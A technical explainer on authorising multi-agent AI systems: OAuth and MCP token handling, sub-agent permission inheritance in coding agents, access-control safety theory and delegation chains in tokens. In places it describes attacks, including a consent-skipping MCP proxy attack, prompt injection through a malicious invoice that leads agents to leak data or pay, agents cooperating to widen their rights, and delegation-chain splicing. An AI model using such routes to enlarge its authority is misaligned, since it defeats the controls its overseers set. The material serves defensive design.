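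For passthrough to work, the storage service would have to accept tokens issued for the invoice tool. An attacker who compromised the tool could then use Maya's token directly at the storage service, and at any other service that accepted it. The coordinator could also call the storage service directly, avoiding any limit the tool sets on downloads. And the storage service's log could show the coordinator as the source of a request that the tool had sent.

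The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the tool to use a separate token, issued by the authorisation server that the storage service relies on. Kasselman and colleagues suggest token exchange, in which the tool trades the coordinator's token for one that works only at the storage service and can still name Maya as the subject. South's white paper reported in October 2025 that developers often improvised this step because MCP had not fully standardised it.

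### What Maya sees on the consent screen

Maya's approval is useful only if she knows which program she is approving, and an attack on some MCP servers lets a program gain access without her knowing. These servers are proxies that connect many agents to an outside service, such as a cloud drive, using one client_id for all of them. When Maya first approves the proxy, the drive's authorisation server may store a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy and sends Maya a link that starts a new request. Her browser sends the cookie, the authorisation server skips the consent screen, and the proxy sends its own authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the drive as Maya, even though she never approved his client.

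The Model Context Protocol guide requires proxies to prevent this by showing their own consent page before they contact the outside service. The page must show the client's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the authorization code.

Even an accurate consent page may name only the application and not the agent inside it. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes a fix for ordinary OAuth. The application would identify the specific agent in its first request, so that Maya could see which one she was authorising. When the application later exchanged the authorisation code for an access token, it would also present the agent's own token to prove that the agent she authorised was taking part. The access token would record Maya, the application and the agent.

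The draft expired in February 2026, and its IETF page lists no replacement. The nearest later work, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, draft of April 30, 2026), sets common rules for the "act" field across several kinds of token, including a way to mark what type of entity the actor is. It would help the invoice store interpret a token, but it is mainly about tokens and doesn't fill the gap on Maya's screen. That version was also due to expire on November 1 unless McGuinness renewed it.

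Many employees will never see such a screen. Under an extension that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project now lists as stable, an administrator approves a server once for the whole organisation, and employees get access through their existing groups. This spares Maya requests that she would probably click through without reading. But the company has also made the decision for her, and she may not know which tools act in her name.

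### A delegation that the user signs

In all these designs, the authorisation server attests that Maya delegated something. South, Marro and colleagues propose that Maya sign the delegation herself. Their design uses three tokens. The first is the ordinary ID token Maya gets when she logs in through an OpenID provider, a service that confirms users' identities to other services. The second describes the agent, with a unique identifier and possibly documentation and known limitations. The third is the delegation token, which Maya signs. It contains references to the other two, such as fingerprints of their contents, an expiry time and any limits she sets. Before granting access, a service checks that the references match and the signatures are valid.

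Describing an agent to the services it uses can prevent errors unrelated to theft. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's own credentials. The portal offers the agent every record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent had identified itself as text-only, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

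Maya's signature also gives stronger evidence than an "act" field. Whoever controls the authorisation server could issue a token that names her for a job she never requested, but could not forge her signature without her key. But if the agent's vendor holds the key and signs automatically whenever she starts a task, the signature proves little more than the vendor's own records would. If she holds it herself, she needs a safe place for it and a way to replace it if she loses her laptop. The design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, but an existing invoice store would still need new software to check the delegation token.

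A signed delegation can remain valid after Maya has gone home, but the usual procedure in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) needs her at the start. The MCP roadmap acknowledges that authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". It adds that the caller is increasingly an agent working for an absent user, or one creating sub-agents that should have less authority than their parent. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) announced that agent identity had become a priority. The planned work draws on existing standards, including token exchange.

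## What a new agent receives from the agent that creates it

Maya's approval covers the coordinator, but the coordinator leaves most of the work to the agents it creates. Some rule has to determine what the 40 readers and the mail agent may do. The obvious rule is that a child should never have more authority than its parent. This works well for the readers but is harder to apply to the mail agent, which needs a permission that the coordinator perhaps shouldn't have.

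### Four rules, tried on the mail agent

Suppose the company lets the coordinator read invoices for Maya but not send mail outside the company. The security team set this limit because a program that reads text from 40 outsiders and can also write to outsiders gives an attacker both a way in and a way out. The mail agent has to write to the auditor, but it doesn't need to open any folders.

If a child agent inherits all of its creator's permissions, the mail agent can read all 40 folders but can't send the summary, because the coordinator has no permission to send outside mail. The company could give the coordinator that permission, but every agent that reads invoices would then inherit it too. An agent could then follow instructions in a malicious invoice and mail the other suppliers' bank details to a stranger.

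If the coordinator chooses a subset of its own permissions for each child, it can give each reader access to one folder and allow the mail agent only to email the auditor. But it can't pass on permissions it lacks, so it must hold all of these itself. It also reads the notes of all 40 readers, so an instruction that one reader copies from an invoice can reach the coordinator, which has the most power to act on it. If the coordinator's model chooses the subsets, anyone who manipulates the model can make them larger.

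A child agent that starts with no permissions has to request them. The mail agent could request permission from the authorisation server or from Maya, and the coordinator would never hold that permission. But someone has to judge each request. Maya would soon tire of reviewing 41 requests, and an automatic approver would have little information about the mail agent beyond the description the coordinator wrote.

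The remaining option is to give the child rights that its parent lacks. For example, an administrator could approve a template for a mail agent that may send one message to a listed auditor. The coordinator still couldn't send mail itself, but it could get nearly the same result by creating a mail agent and telling it what to write. The arrangement therefore protects the company only through the template's limits, such as the fixed recipient and the single message.

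Something other than the parent needs to enforce those limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification of how an application's set of agents and their permissions may grow. A separate control program enforces the specification, so the limits don't depend on any agent's self-restraint. The prototype demonstrates part of the design.

### Unix processes and grid computing

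Unix and similar systems, including Linux and macOS, use full inheritance by default. A process, or running copy of a program, starts another by copying itself, and the copy keeps the same user ID. The operating system checks that ID when a process tries to open a file, so any program Maya starts can open whatever she can, and any program started by that one can too. An agent on her laptop therefore gets all her access without anyone deciding to grant it.

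Unix can also give a child more rights than its parent has. An administrator can mark a program file so that the program runs with the rights of the file's owner, whoever starts it. The command for changing a password traditionally works like this, because it has to update a file that ordinary users can't write to. This is reasonably safe because the command does one narrow job and engineers can read its code, but a user who finds a way to make it do something else gains the owner's rights. A mail agent that runs on a language model is a poor candidate for this, although the fixed program that delivers its mail might be a good one.

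Grid computing came closer to Maya's situation. Research institutions linked their computers so that one job could run across many of them and start new processes on distant machines. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Welch and colleagues, 2004) standardised a way to give these processes identities and rights. In its example, an engineer named Steve wants a transfer service to move large files while his laptop is offline, so the service has to act for him at each storage machine.

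The service generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to Steve's software in a request. His software signs a proxy certificate for that key. No private key travels between them, and no central authority is needed, which makes it practical to create identities during a job. The name in the new certificate is Steve's name plus one component. If the service signs a certificate for another program, that program's name gets another component, so each name lists the whole line of descent.

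The certificate also says what its holder inherits. "Inherit all" passes on everything, so that the holder effectively impersonates the issuer. "Independent" passes on nothing, and the holder has only the rights that someone grants to its new name. Any other policy restricts the inheritance in some way. The general rule is:

child's rights = rights granted to the child ∪ (issuer's rights ∩ policy)

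The symbol ∪ means union, everything in either set. Suppose Steve may use files A and B, his policy lets the child use A and C, and a trusted authority separately lets the child read D. The child can use A and read D. It can't use B, because the policy leaves it out, or C, because Steve never had access to it.

This covers both kinds of agent in Maya's job. Each reading agent would get a restricted certificate for one folder. The mail agent would get an independent certificate, and the mail system would separately give it permission to write to the auditor.

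The restricted policy was the weak point. Tuecke and colleagues left others to define a language for restrictions, and IANA's *Proxy Certificate Policy Languages* (2004), the official register of such languages, lists only "inherit all" and "independent". Anyone who wanted to issue a certificate for one folder had to agree privately with the storage service on how to write "one folder". A service that can't interpret a policy must refuse the request or ignore the whole chain of certificates. This rule is safe, but it gives people a reason to use "inherit all", which every service can interpret. The standard also had no mechanism for revoking a proxy certificate.

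### Whether a child may create children

A proxy certificate can carry a number that limits how many generations may follow it. Zero means that the holder can't sign another proxy certificate, and leaving the number out means no limit. A different working group had earlier considered such a number and rejected it while designing SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), whose certificates tie a permission directly to a key instead of to a person's name. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) describes three camps in that debate.

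One camp wanted no control over delegation. It argued that someone forbidden to pass on a permission could still lend out his private key or run a service that signs requests for other people, so a ban would only encourage bad habits. Another camp wanted a yes/no flag to allow or forbid further delegation. For example, the US Commerce Department might authorise a manufacturer to declare a cryptographic product exportable, but forbid the manufacturer to delegate that permission because the department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer. The third camp wanted a numerical limit on how far a permission could spread.

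The group chose the flag over the number in the original design because nobody could predict the right depth. Someone might always need one more level, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. A limit on depth also doesn't limit how many people receive the permission at each level.

Both objections are stronger for agents. If the coordinator allows no further generations, a reader agent that finds a badly scanned invoice can't create a helper to decipher it, and nobody knew about the scan when the limit was set. And if each agent creates slightly more children, the family can nearly double in size without getting any deeper.

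The argument for no control also applies to agents, but less fully. A reader agent that can't create sub-agents can still pass part of its work to an existing agent. But it can't lend out its key if engineers keep the key in a separate process, much as Ellison et al. hoped hardware would prevent copying.

The group also considered whether someone could be allowed to pass on a permission but not use it. It saw no benefit, because the holder could create a new key for himself and delegate the permission to it. The coordinator could get around the restriction in a similar way if it can create mail agents at will, although the template at least limits what a new mail agent can send. SPKI had no equivalent of the template.

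### What coding agents pass on by default

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software on a developer's behalf. Both can create sub-agents, which by default inherit broadly from the agent that created them.

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a child in Claude Code inherits the main conversation's tools, including those from MCP servers, with some exceptions, such as the tool for asking the user a question. A developer can define a type of sub-agent that can use only certain tools, but this does not restrict which folders those tools can reach. If the child uses a server that the session has already configured, it shares the parent's connection, so it would have no separate login to identify it to an invoice store behind that server.

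The child also inherits the permission mode, which determines what the agent can do without asking the user. Its definition can set a different mode, but if the main conversation accepts file edits automatically or skips all permission prompts, the child does the same. If the main conversation asks before each edit, the definition can let the child edit without asking, but can't let it skip all prompts. A definition can also connect the child to an MCP server that the parent can't use. Claude Code therefore allows children to have rights their parents lack, but for security reasons it ignores permission mode and MCP server settings in definitions that come with a plug-in.

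Permissions can also pass from a sub-agent to the agent that created it. When a background sub-agent needs approval, the prompt appears in the user's main session. If the user approves the action for the rest of the session, the approval also applies to the main conversation.

Codex had similar rules in June 2026. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a child inherits the parent's sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that its commands can use. The child also inherits any setting that its definition omits, such as the list of MCP servers. A developer can define a type of sub-agent as read-only, but if the user has changed the limits during the session, Codex applies those changes to the child even where they contradict its definition. These changes include the flag `--yolo`, which turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

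In both products, then, relaxing the parent's limits can remove a child's stricter ones. This is convenient because a user who has turned off prompts for the parent doesn't want them from each child. But the user may have set stricter limits for a child because it reads untrusted material.

The products also limit how deeply agents can be nested and how many can exist at once. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation and 20 sub-agents running at once, with no limit on the total over a session. Codex allowed one layer and six open agents, so a coordinator would have to work through its 40 readers in batches. OpenAI's stated reasons for keeping the nesting shallow are cost, delay and the load on the user's machine, not permissions.

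### Why no general test can predict where a right will end up

These defaults determine what a child has when it starts. Agents can also pass on permissions later, so the company wants to know in advance whether the reader for supplier 7 could ever gain access to the payroll folder. *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, showed that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system.

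Their model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Subjects have columns too, because one subject can have rights over another. The only way to change the table is through a fixed list of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The following command would let a parent create a reader:

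```
command create_reader(parent, child, folder)
  if read in [parent, folder]
  then create subject child
       enter control into [parent, child]
       enter read into [child, folder]
```

A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that didn't contain it before. The safety question is whether this can happen from a given starting table. The answer doesn't depend on what the subjects want or how likely they are to run a command, so the question suits agents, because nobody can predict which steps they will take.

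*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005), a lecture, outlines the proof, which uses the table to imitate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite list of instructions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

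The simulation represents each square of the tape as a subject. A right that the subject holds over itself stands for the symbol in that square, and another right marks the position of the head and the machine's current state. Each subject also has a right over the next one, which keeps the squares in order. Every instruction of the machine becomes a command. For example, if a subject has the rights for "state 3" and "symbol 1", the command replaces the symbol and gives the right for the new state to the neighbouring subject. When the head runs off the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject.

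A Turing machine can be written as a list of commands that leaks one particular right exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that could answer the safety question for every list of commands could therefore tell whether any given Turing machine stops, which Turing had proved impossible.

The proof depends on creation to supply unlimited tape. Without creation, the table has a fixed size. With 42 agents, 40 folders and two possible rights, and ignoring the agents' rights over each other, there are 42 × 40 × 2 = 3,360 places where a right is either present or absent. That gives 2³³⁶⁰ possible tables, a finite number but far too many to check one by one. Banning deletion instead of creation leaves the question undecidable, even if commands can only add rights and create subjects, and each command tests no more than two rights.

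Despite the theorem, a particular company's rules may still be possible to check. Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* disputes the "myth" that safety is undecidable wherever users can pass on their own rights. For one well-known scheme of this kind, it gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by the same researchers, reports two errors in the 1976 paper. One is in a proof about systems whose commands each perform only a single operation, so it doesn't affect the general result.

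### Two kinds of system that can be checked

The take-grant model replaces the free choice of commands with a few fixed rules. A subject with the "take" right over another can copy any right that the other holds. A subject with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Any subject can create a new subject and receive whatever rights it chooses over that subject. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented this system in 1976 and that its security can be decided in time proportional to its size.

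Creation has a surprising effect here. Suppose the coordinator can take rights from the reader for supplier 7, but neither can grant the other anything. Rights should then flow only upwards. But the two can get round this:

1. The reader creates a scratch agent, with both take and grant rights over it.
2. The coordinator takes from the reader the right to grant things to the scratch agent.
3. The coordinator grants the scratch agent access to supplier 8's folder.
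4. The reader takes that access from the scratch agent.

The reader can now open supplier 8's folder. Both agents had to cooperate, but an instruction in an invoice might get them to if the reader repeated it to the coordinator. Because of this trick, the direction of a link between two active subjects doesn't matter. To find out whether a reader can get a right, we only need to check whether a chain of take and grant links connects it to a subject that has the right. A computer can do this quickly, but the answer will often be unwelcome. In Maya's job, all agents with such a link to the coordinator are connected to each other.

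Ravi Sandhu looked for restrictions that would keep the rules flexible but still allow useful analysis. In *Analysis of Acyclic Attenuating Systems for the SSR Protection Model*, he notes that analysis is particularly difficult when subjects can create new ones. He therefore gives each subject a type and specifies which types may create which. In Maya's case, a coordinator could create readers and mail agents, and a reader could create a text converter. If no type can create one above it, creation is acyclic, and no line of descent can have more generations than there are types.

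Sandhu later added types to the access matrix itself. In this typed access matrix, a subject keeps the type it had at creation. If creation is acyclic and no command deletes rights, the safety question becomes decidable. Roughly, an analyst creates one child of every permitted kind, because identical siblings could not obtain anything new, and then lets the agents pass on rights until nothing changes. This can still take impractically long, but Sandhu found an efficient version in which each command involves at most three subjects or objects. Despite the ban on deletion, a company can revoke rights and still use the analysis if somebody could restore them, because the analysis covers the worst case.

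Many agents don't fit this scheme, because they create agents of their own type. Claude Code's general-purpose sub-agent, for example, can create further general-purpose sub-agents, so the number of types no longer limits the number of generations. Sandhu's earlier models allow a type to create its own type if creation is attenuating, meaning that the child gets no more rights than its parent had. The analysis can then use the parent to represent all its copies, since a copy can't do anything that the parent couldn't. The rule that a child should never exceed its parent therefore limits damage and also makes it possible to analyze a system whose agents copy themselves.

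A loop through two types, such as a reader that creates a converter that creates another reader, is harder to prevent. Claude Code lets a developer list the types that an agent may create, but it applies the list only if the agent runs as the main conversation and ignores it in a sub-agent's definition. The developer can therefore restrict which types the main agent creates but cannot set such limits for each sub-agent type, so only the depth limit guarantees that a loop ends.

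### What limits on depth, number and lifetime change

A depth limit alone does not make the general safety question decidable. In the imitation of a Turing machine, a single coordinator could create every square of the tape itself. The squares would all be its children, so the family could grow forever with only one generation below the coordinator. This is a version of the SPKI group's objection about width.

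A limit on the total number of subjects and objects makes the question decidable, because there are finitely many possible tables. A limit on how many agents run at once is weaker. Claude Code, for example, can resume a finished sub-agent, and resumed agents don't count against the limit of 20 when they start, so the number of agents that could still act can be much larger than 20.

Short lifetimes don't stop growth if each agent can create a successor just before it expires. A child therefore has to expire no later than its parent, so that all the agents created for a job expire by the time it ends. If the company also limits how fast agents can create others, it limits how many can exist at once. With ten new agents a minute in total and a lifetime of 30 minutes, there can be at most about 300. An agent may still outlive its parent, for example if the parent crashes.

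Even so, a table with 300 agents has far too many possible states to search exhaustively. Limiting the number and lifetime of agents mainly reduces cost and the damage from a mistake. To predict which agents could obtain a right, the company has to restrict the rules themselves, with types and attenuation.

### Tracing each right back to a person

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, take a different approach. In their design, an agent doesn't receive a copy of its parent's rights. Each time it makes a request, the system works out whether the agent is entitled to access through a chain of delegations that starts with a person. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, distinguish six types of delegation:

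| Type | Restriction | Example from Maya's job |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | The coordinator can do whatever Maya can |
| Scoped | Certain actions or resources | A reader can open one supplier's folder |
| Conditional | A condition must hold | The coordinator works only inside the company network |
| Depth-bounded | At most K further delegations | With K = 1, the coordinator can delegate to readers, but they can't delegate further |
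| Temporal | A time limit | The delegation ends at six o'clock |
| Group | Several people must approve | Maya and her manager both approve the message to the auditor |

The design builds on relation-based access control, which derives permissions from relationships such as "Maya is a viewer of this folder". It adds agents, sessions and scopes to an organisation's existing rules. A session represents an agent at work, and a scope is a part of the organisation's resources, such as a project. An agent can open a folder if a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may open the folder, and if it has an active session in the folder's scope or in a larger scope that contains the folder's scope.

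Ibrahim and Li prove that, however many agents there are, the additions leave people's own permissions unchanged and no agent gets access without meeting both conditions. They don't predict which delegations someone will add later, so they answer a narrower question than Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked.

The rule offers a solution for the mail agent because it doesn't require a parent to have the same access as its child. Maya may write to the auditor, so the mail agent can too if it has a session in the right scope. Its parent, the coordinator, has no such session and can't. The mail agent therefore has a right that the coordinator lacks, but no right that Maya lacks. The system has to prevent the coordinator from opening its own session in the mail scope.

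The proof guarantees that an authorised person is at the start of the chain, but not that this person made the request, which matters when users share a coordinator. Suppose a senior colleague and a trainee have both delegated to their department's coordinator. The trainee, who has access to five folders, asks for a summary of a sixth, which the colleague can access. The coordinator creates a reader with a session scoped to that folder, and the check succeeds because a valid chain leads from the colleague through the coordinator to the reader. The company could avoid this by giving the coordinator a separate identity for each user.

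Ibrahim and Li also describe how the design would contain a prompt injection. A planning agent creates one agent to read a design document and another to change code. The document contains an instruction to push the code to production. The reading agent can't do that because it only has permission to read, and the document can't expand that permission. But the design doesn't ensure that the planner decides sensibly, so the planner could still delegate the change to the coding agent if it accepted the reading agent's report.

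Ibrahim and Li tested performance on artificial data for two kinds of system, one with folders and documents like Google Drive and one with workspaces and channels like Slack. They compared the ordinary rules with the extended ones in 13 scenarios, the largest with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took at most 32% longer with the extended rules and stayed below 7 milliseconds. The average time more than doubled in the larger scenarios because a minority of checks became much slower. Recording a new delegation and session took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. At that speed, registering all 41 of Maya's sub-agents one after another would take less than half a second.

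These figures are weak evidence about large families of agents. The generated chains went from a person to an agent and then through at most two more agents, and the delegations that Ibrahim and Li added during the tests all ran directly from a person to an agent. They did not measure what happens when agents rapidly create many generations of agents while the system is checking their requests.

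## Recording a chain of delegation in access tokens

Ibrahim and Li's system traces a request to a person by looking up delegations in the company's central records. A service without access to those records has to get the same information from the access token. Suppose reader 7 finds a badly scanned invoice and asks another agent, a converter, to turn it into text. Maya authorised the coordinator, the coordinator authorised the reader, and the reader authorised the converter, but the invoice store receives a request only from the converter.

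### Narrowing at every step

South's white paper calls this recursive delegation. It argues that the store must be able to verify the whole path back to Maya cryptographically, not just the identity of the last agent. Permissions should also narrow along the way, which the paper calls scope attenuation:

converter's scope ⊆ reader's scope ⊆ coordinator's scope ⊆ what Maya approved

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the scope on its left is also in the scope on its right. Neighbouring scopes may be equal, so an agent can pass on all of its own scope but no more. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) also applies the rule to time, so a child's token may not expire later than the token it came from.

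*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority drift" for cases where these limits fail and the permission that reaches the final service is broader, harder to attribute or longer-lived than the one the person granted. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the read-only limit, and the payment service accepts the sub-agent's valid credential. Authority becomes harder to attribute if that credential identifies only the software and not the user. It lasts too long if the token still works after the summary is finished.

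Attenuation would prevent the payment only if the finance agent's authority came from the user. If the finance agent has standing permission to pay suppliers, the first agent can ask for the payment in a message without delegating anything, and no token will record the request.

### Nested "act" claims

A token can already list several agents. The "act" field, which names the agent acting for Maya, can contain another "act" field for the agent before it:

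```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "scope": "invoices:read:supplier-7:scan-3",
  "act": {
    "sub": "converter",
    "act": {
      "sub": "reader-7",
      "act": { "sub": "finance-coordinator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost agent, the converter, is the one acting now. Under the token exchange standard (RFC 8693), a service must base its decision on the token's top-level fields and this current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". The invoice store can log that the request came through reader 7, but under the standard it can't refuse the request for that reason, even if the company knows that an attacker controls reader 7.

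The nested fields also don't record the permissions at each step. The token has a single scope, the converter's, so the store can't check whether reader 7 was entitled to pass that scope on. The authorisation server writes the whole list itself, so the token contains no evidence from the coordinator if its operators later deny that it delegated anything to reader 7.

### A record for each delegation

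*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate top-level field, "delegation_chain", containing a list with one record for each delegation between agents, starting with the most recent.

Every record must contain the identifiers of the delegating and receiving agents, the time, and the authorisation server's signature. It may also contain the scope, a more detailed policy that a machine can enforce, a short description of the work, and a reference to Maya's original consent. Liu and colleagues recommend that the delegating agent sign the record too, so that an attacker who takes over the authorisation server can't invent a delegation by the coordinator, and the coordinator's operators can't deny a real one.

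But the signatures on a record don't cover the user's name, so if the record also lacks the reference to Maya's consent, a compromised authorisation server could copy a genuine delegation from her token into a colleague's.

To get a token for reader 7, the coordinator sends the authorisation server its own access token, the reader's identifier and the scope the reader should have. The server checks that the coordinator's token is valid and permits delegation, that the requested scope is within the coordinator's, that the reader's identity is genuine and active, and that the request is recent. It then issues a token with Maya as the subject, the reader as the actor and a new record at the top of the list. Liu and colleagues define only one new request parameter, the receiving agent's identifier, so it is unclear how the coordinator's signature would reach the server.

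The server can also pause to request Maya's approval. Liu and colleagues recommend this for high-risk operations and whenever the user has not authorised the receiving agent before. Every reader in Maya's job is new, so she would get 40 requests unless she had given a standing authorisation for any reader in the finance department.

### A valid chain and an invalid one

With shortened identifiers, the main part of the converter's token would look like this:

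```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "converter" },
  "scope": "invoices:read:supplier-7:scan-3",
  "delegation_chain": [
    {
      "delegator_id": "reader-7",
      "delegatee_id": "converter",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1799139840,
      "scope": "invoices:read:supplier-7:scan-3",
      "delegator_signature": "...",
      "as_signature": "..."
    },
    {
      "delegator_id": "finance-coordinator",
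      "delegatee_id": "reader-7",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1799139720,
      "scope": "invoices:read:supplier-7",
      "delegator_signature": "...",
      "as_signature": "..."
    }
  ]
}
```

The invoice store verifies the signature on the token and the server's signature on each record, and should also verify the agents' signatures. It then checks that the records form a continuous chain, which they do because Reader 7 receives authority in the older record and delegates in the newer one, two minutes later. The converter, which receives authority in the newer record, matches the "act" field. The scope narrows from one folder to one scan in that folder. The store should also confirm that Maya's original authorisation is still valid and that every agent in the list is active. If every check passes, it accepts the request.

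If the token and its newest record instead have the scope "invoices:read:supplier-8", the store must reject the chain, because reader 7 had access only to folder 7 and couldn't pass on access to folder 8. The records still link correctly, and Maya and the coordinator may both open folder 8, so a store that received only the nested "act" fields and the final scope could not detect the problem.

The authorisation server should have refused to issue that token, so the store's check mainly protects against faults in the server. The check also needs a scope in each record, but scopes are optional. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the records have no scopes, so the store has to rely on the server to have compared them.

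Comparing permissions also takes care, because as text "invoices:read:supplier-7" is just a different name from "invoices:read". The company has to define the longer name as the narrower permission. Detailed policies are harder to compare. In one of the draft's examples, agent A gives agent B a policy that allows only "cart_op", and B gives agent C a policy that allows only "inventory_check" for one item. Read literally, these policies let C do something that B may not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing policies automatically can take too much computation or even be impossible, and let the store rely on the server's signature instead.

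Another example shows that permissions can widen before the chain begins. The user approved a shopping assistant to "manage cart", and the agents then checked stock. A note in the token rates this change of meaning as "medium". The attenuation rule can't detect the change because it compares each scope with the one before it, not with what the user intended.

The draft's rule for joining records also has an error. It requires the delegating agent in the older record to match the receiving agent in the newer one. In Maya's chain, this compares the coordinator with the converter and rejects a valid token. The draft's own two-step example fails for the same reason. A two-step chain would pass only if the second agent delegated the authority back to the first.

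The whole chain is invalid if any agent in the list has lost its identity or has an expired key. This helps when an attacker has taken over reader 7. But if reader 7 finishes its notes and the company deletes its identity, the converter loses access halfway through the scan.

Liu and colleagues recommend a limit of five delegations. The earlier family of 781 agents would fit, since its last generation is four delegations from the first agent. A single chain can't record an agent with two parents. Suppose readers 7 and 12 suspect that two suppliers submitted the same receipt, and both ask one converter to compare the scans. The converter could hold two tokens and open each scan with the right one, but no single chain could show that it did the comparison for both readers. Liu and colleagues cover only straight chains and leave agents reached by several paths to future extensions.

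### Transaction tokens

The converter's token works for any request within its scope until it expires, even if the request is unrelated to Maya's job. A transaction token ties authority to one piece of work. When a request enters a company's systems, the service that receives it exchanges the access token for a short-lived, signed transaction token. This token identifies the user or program behind the request and records some of the request's details and its context. Services pass it along as they call each other, so each later service can check that its part of the work belongs to the original request.

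*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts this to jobs with several agents. The user and the agent that obtained the original access token stay the same throughout the transaction. A new field, "agentic_ctx", records the number of steps so far and the first and current agents. When the work passes to another agent, a central token service replaces the token and updates this field.

This changes the meaning of "act", which in an ordinary token exchange names the agent acting now. In Raut's tokens, it would still name the coordinator when the converter made a request, so a store that read both kinds of token the same way would log the wrong agent. Raut also defines a call chain as a sequence of synchronous calls, where each program waits for the next to answer. This suits a converter that returns text within seconds better than an agent that keeps working after its parent has stopped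 waiting.

### Whether two tokens belong together

In a token exchange, the authorisation server verifies both Maya's token and the agent's, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same job. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (2026), which Chiradeep Chhaya sent to the IETF's OAuth working group, describes how an attacker could exploit this.

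Suppose an attacker controls reader 7, which has a token to act for Maya, and steals a credential from a payment agent that works only for the treasurer. The attacker presents both to the server. Because both are genuine, the server issues a signed token that records the payment agent as acting for Maya through reader 7. The payment agent took no part in the exchange, but nothing in the token shows this to the invoice store.

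If the server enforces attenuation, the new token can't do more than reader 7's token could. The danger is greater at services that grant access based on the names in a chain, for example by trusting any request whose chain names the payment agent. The logs also wrongly attribute requests to the payment agent. Chhaya argues from the text of the standard and reports no test against a running server.

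An agent normally delegates in a token exchange by presenting another agent's token together with its own, so the server can't recognise a splicing attack from the form of the request. It has to check whether reader 7 is allowed to delegate to the payment agent.

On the working group's mailing list, Ayesha Dissanayaka suggested that the first token's intended recipient should match the second token's subject. If Maya's token were addressed to reader 7, the attacker couldn't combine it with the payment agent's credential. Chhaya supported this but noted that reader 7 could get round it by first asking the server for a token addressed to the payment agent, so the server would still need a rule about who may delegate to whom. The "may_act" field could list the permitted agents in advance, but Dissanayaka objected that a parent may not know which agents it needs until the job is under way.

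Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services doubted that one rule could fit every company and wanted each authorisation server to decide according to its own risks. He pointed out that a vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra ID, which Chhaya had cited as a precedent, arose because tokens were unsigned and nothing checked which customer they belonged to. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than first presented, but replied that developers can't weigh a risk they have never heard of. As far as Chhaya knew, no mainstream authorisation server checked the integrity of delegation chains.

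Liu and colleagues' proposed procedure removes part of the problem. The delegating agent names the receiver instead of presenting the receiver's credential, and the server should tie the new token to the receiver's key so that the attacker can't use it. But a compromised reader can still name any active agent. The server's check that the reader's token permits delegation doesn't determine which agents may receive the delegation, so the company's policy or Maya must determine that.

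### Size, load and privacy

Each record adds about 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, so five records add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes. Proxies commonly limit the headers of a web request, which include the token, to 8 kilobytes. The token could instead contain a link to a list of the records at the authorisation server. This would keep the token small however long the chain became, but the store would have to fetch the list.

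Every delegation also requires a request to the authorisation server, and Liu and colleagues recommend tokens that last only 5 to 15 minutes. If the 780 sub-agents in the earlier example each worked for an hour, they would need 3,120 tokens at 15 minutes each, or 9,360 at five minutes. Even the larger number averages fewer than three requests a second. Delays are a more serious problem than the number of requests, since they again add up from one generation to the next, and Chhaya warns that an outage would stop all delegation between agents. South's white paper accepts the delay as a consequence of central control, and contrasts this approach with credentials that an agent can narrow without contacting the issuer.

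The chain also reveals information to anyone who can read the token. Signing a token doesn't encrypt it, so the converter could learn that Maya is checking supplier 7 and which agents her company uses for this. Liu and colleagues advise using pseudonyms for agents and keeping descriptions of the work brief. Lombardo agreed that a standard format was needed, but saw the disclosure of past interactions as a reason not to require chains everywhere.

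### The competing drafts

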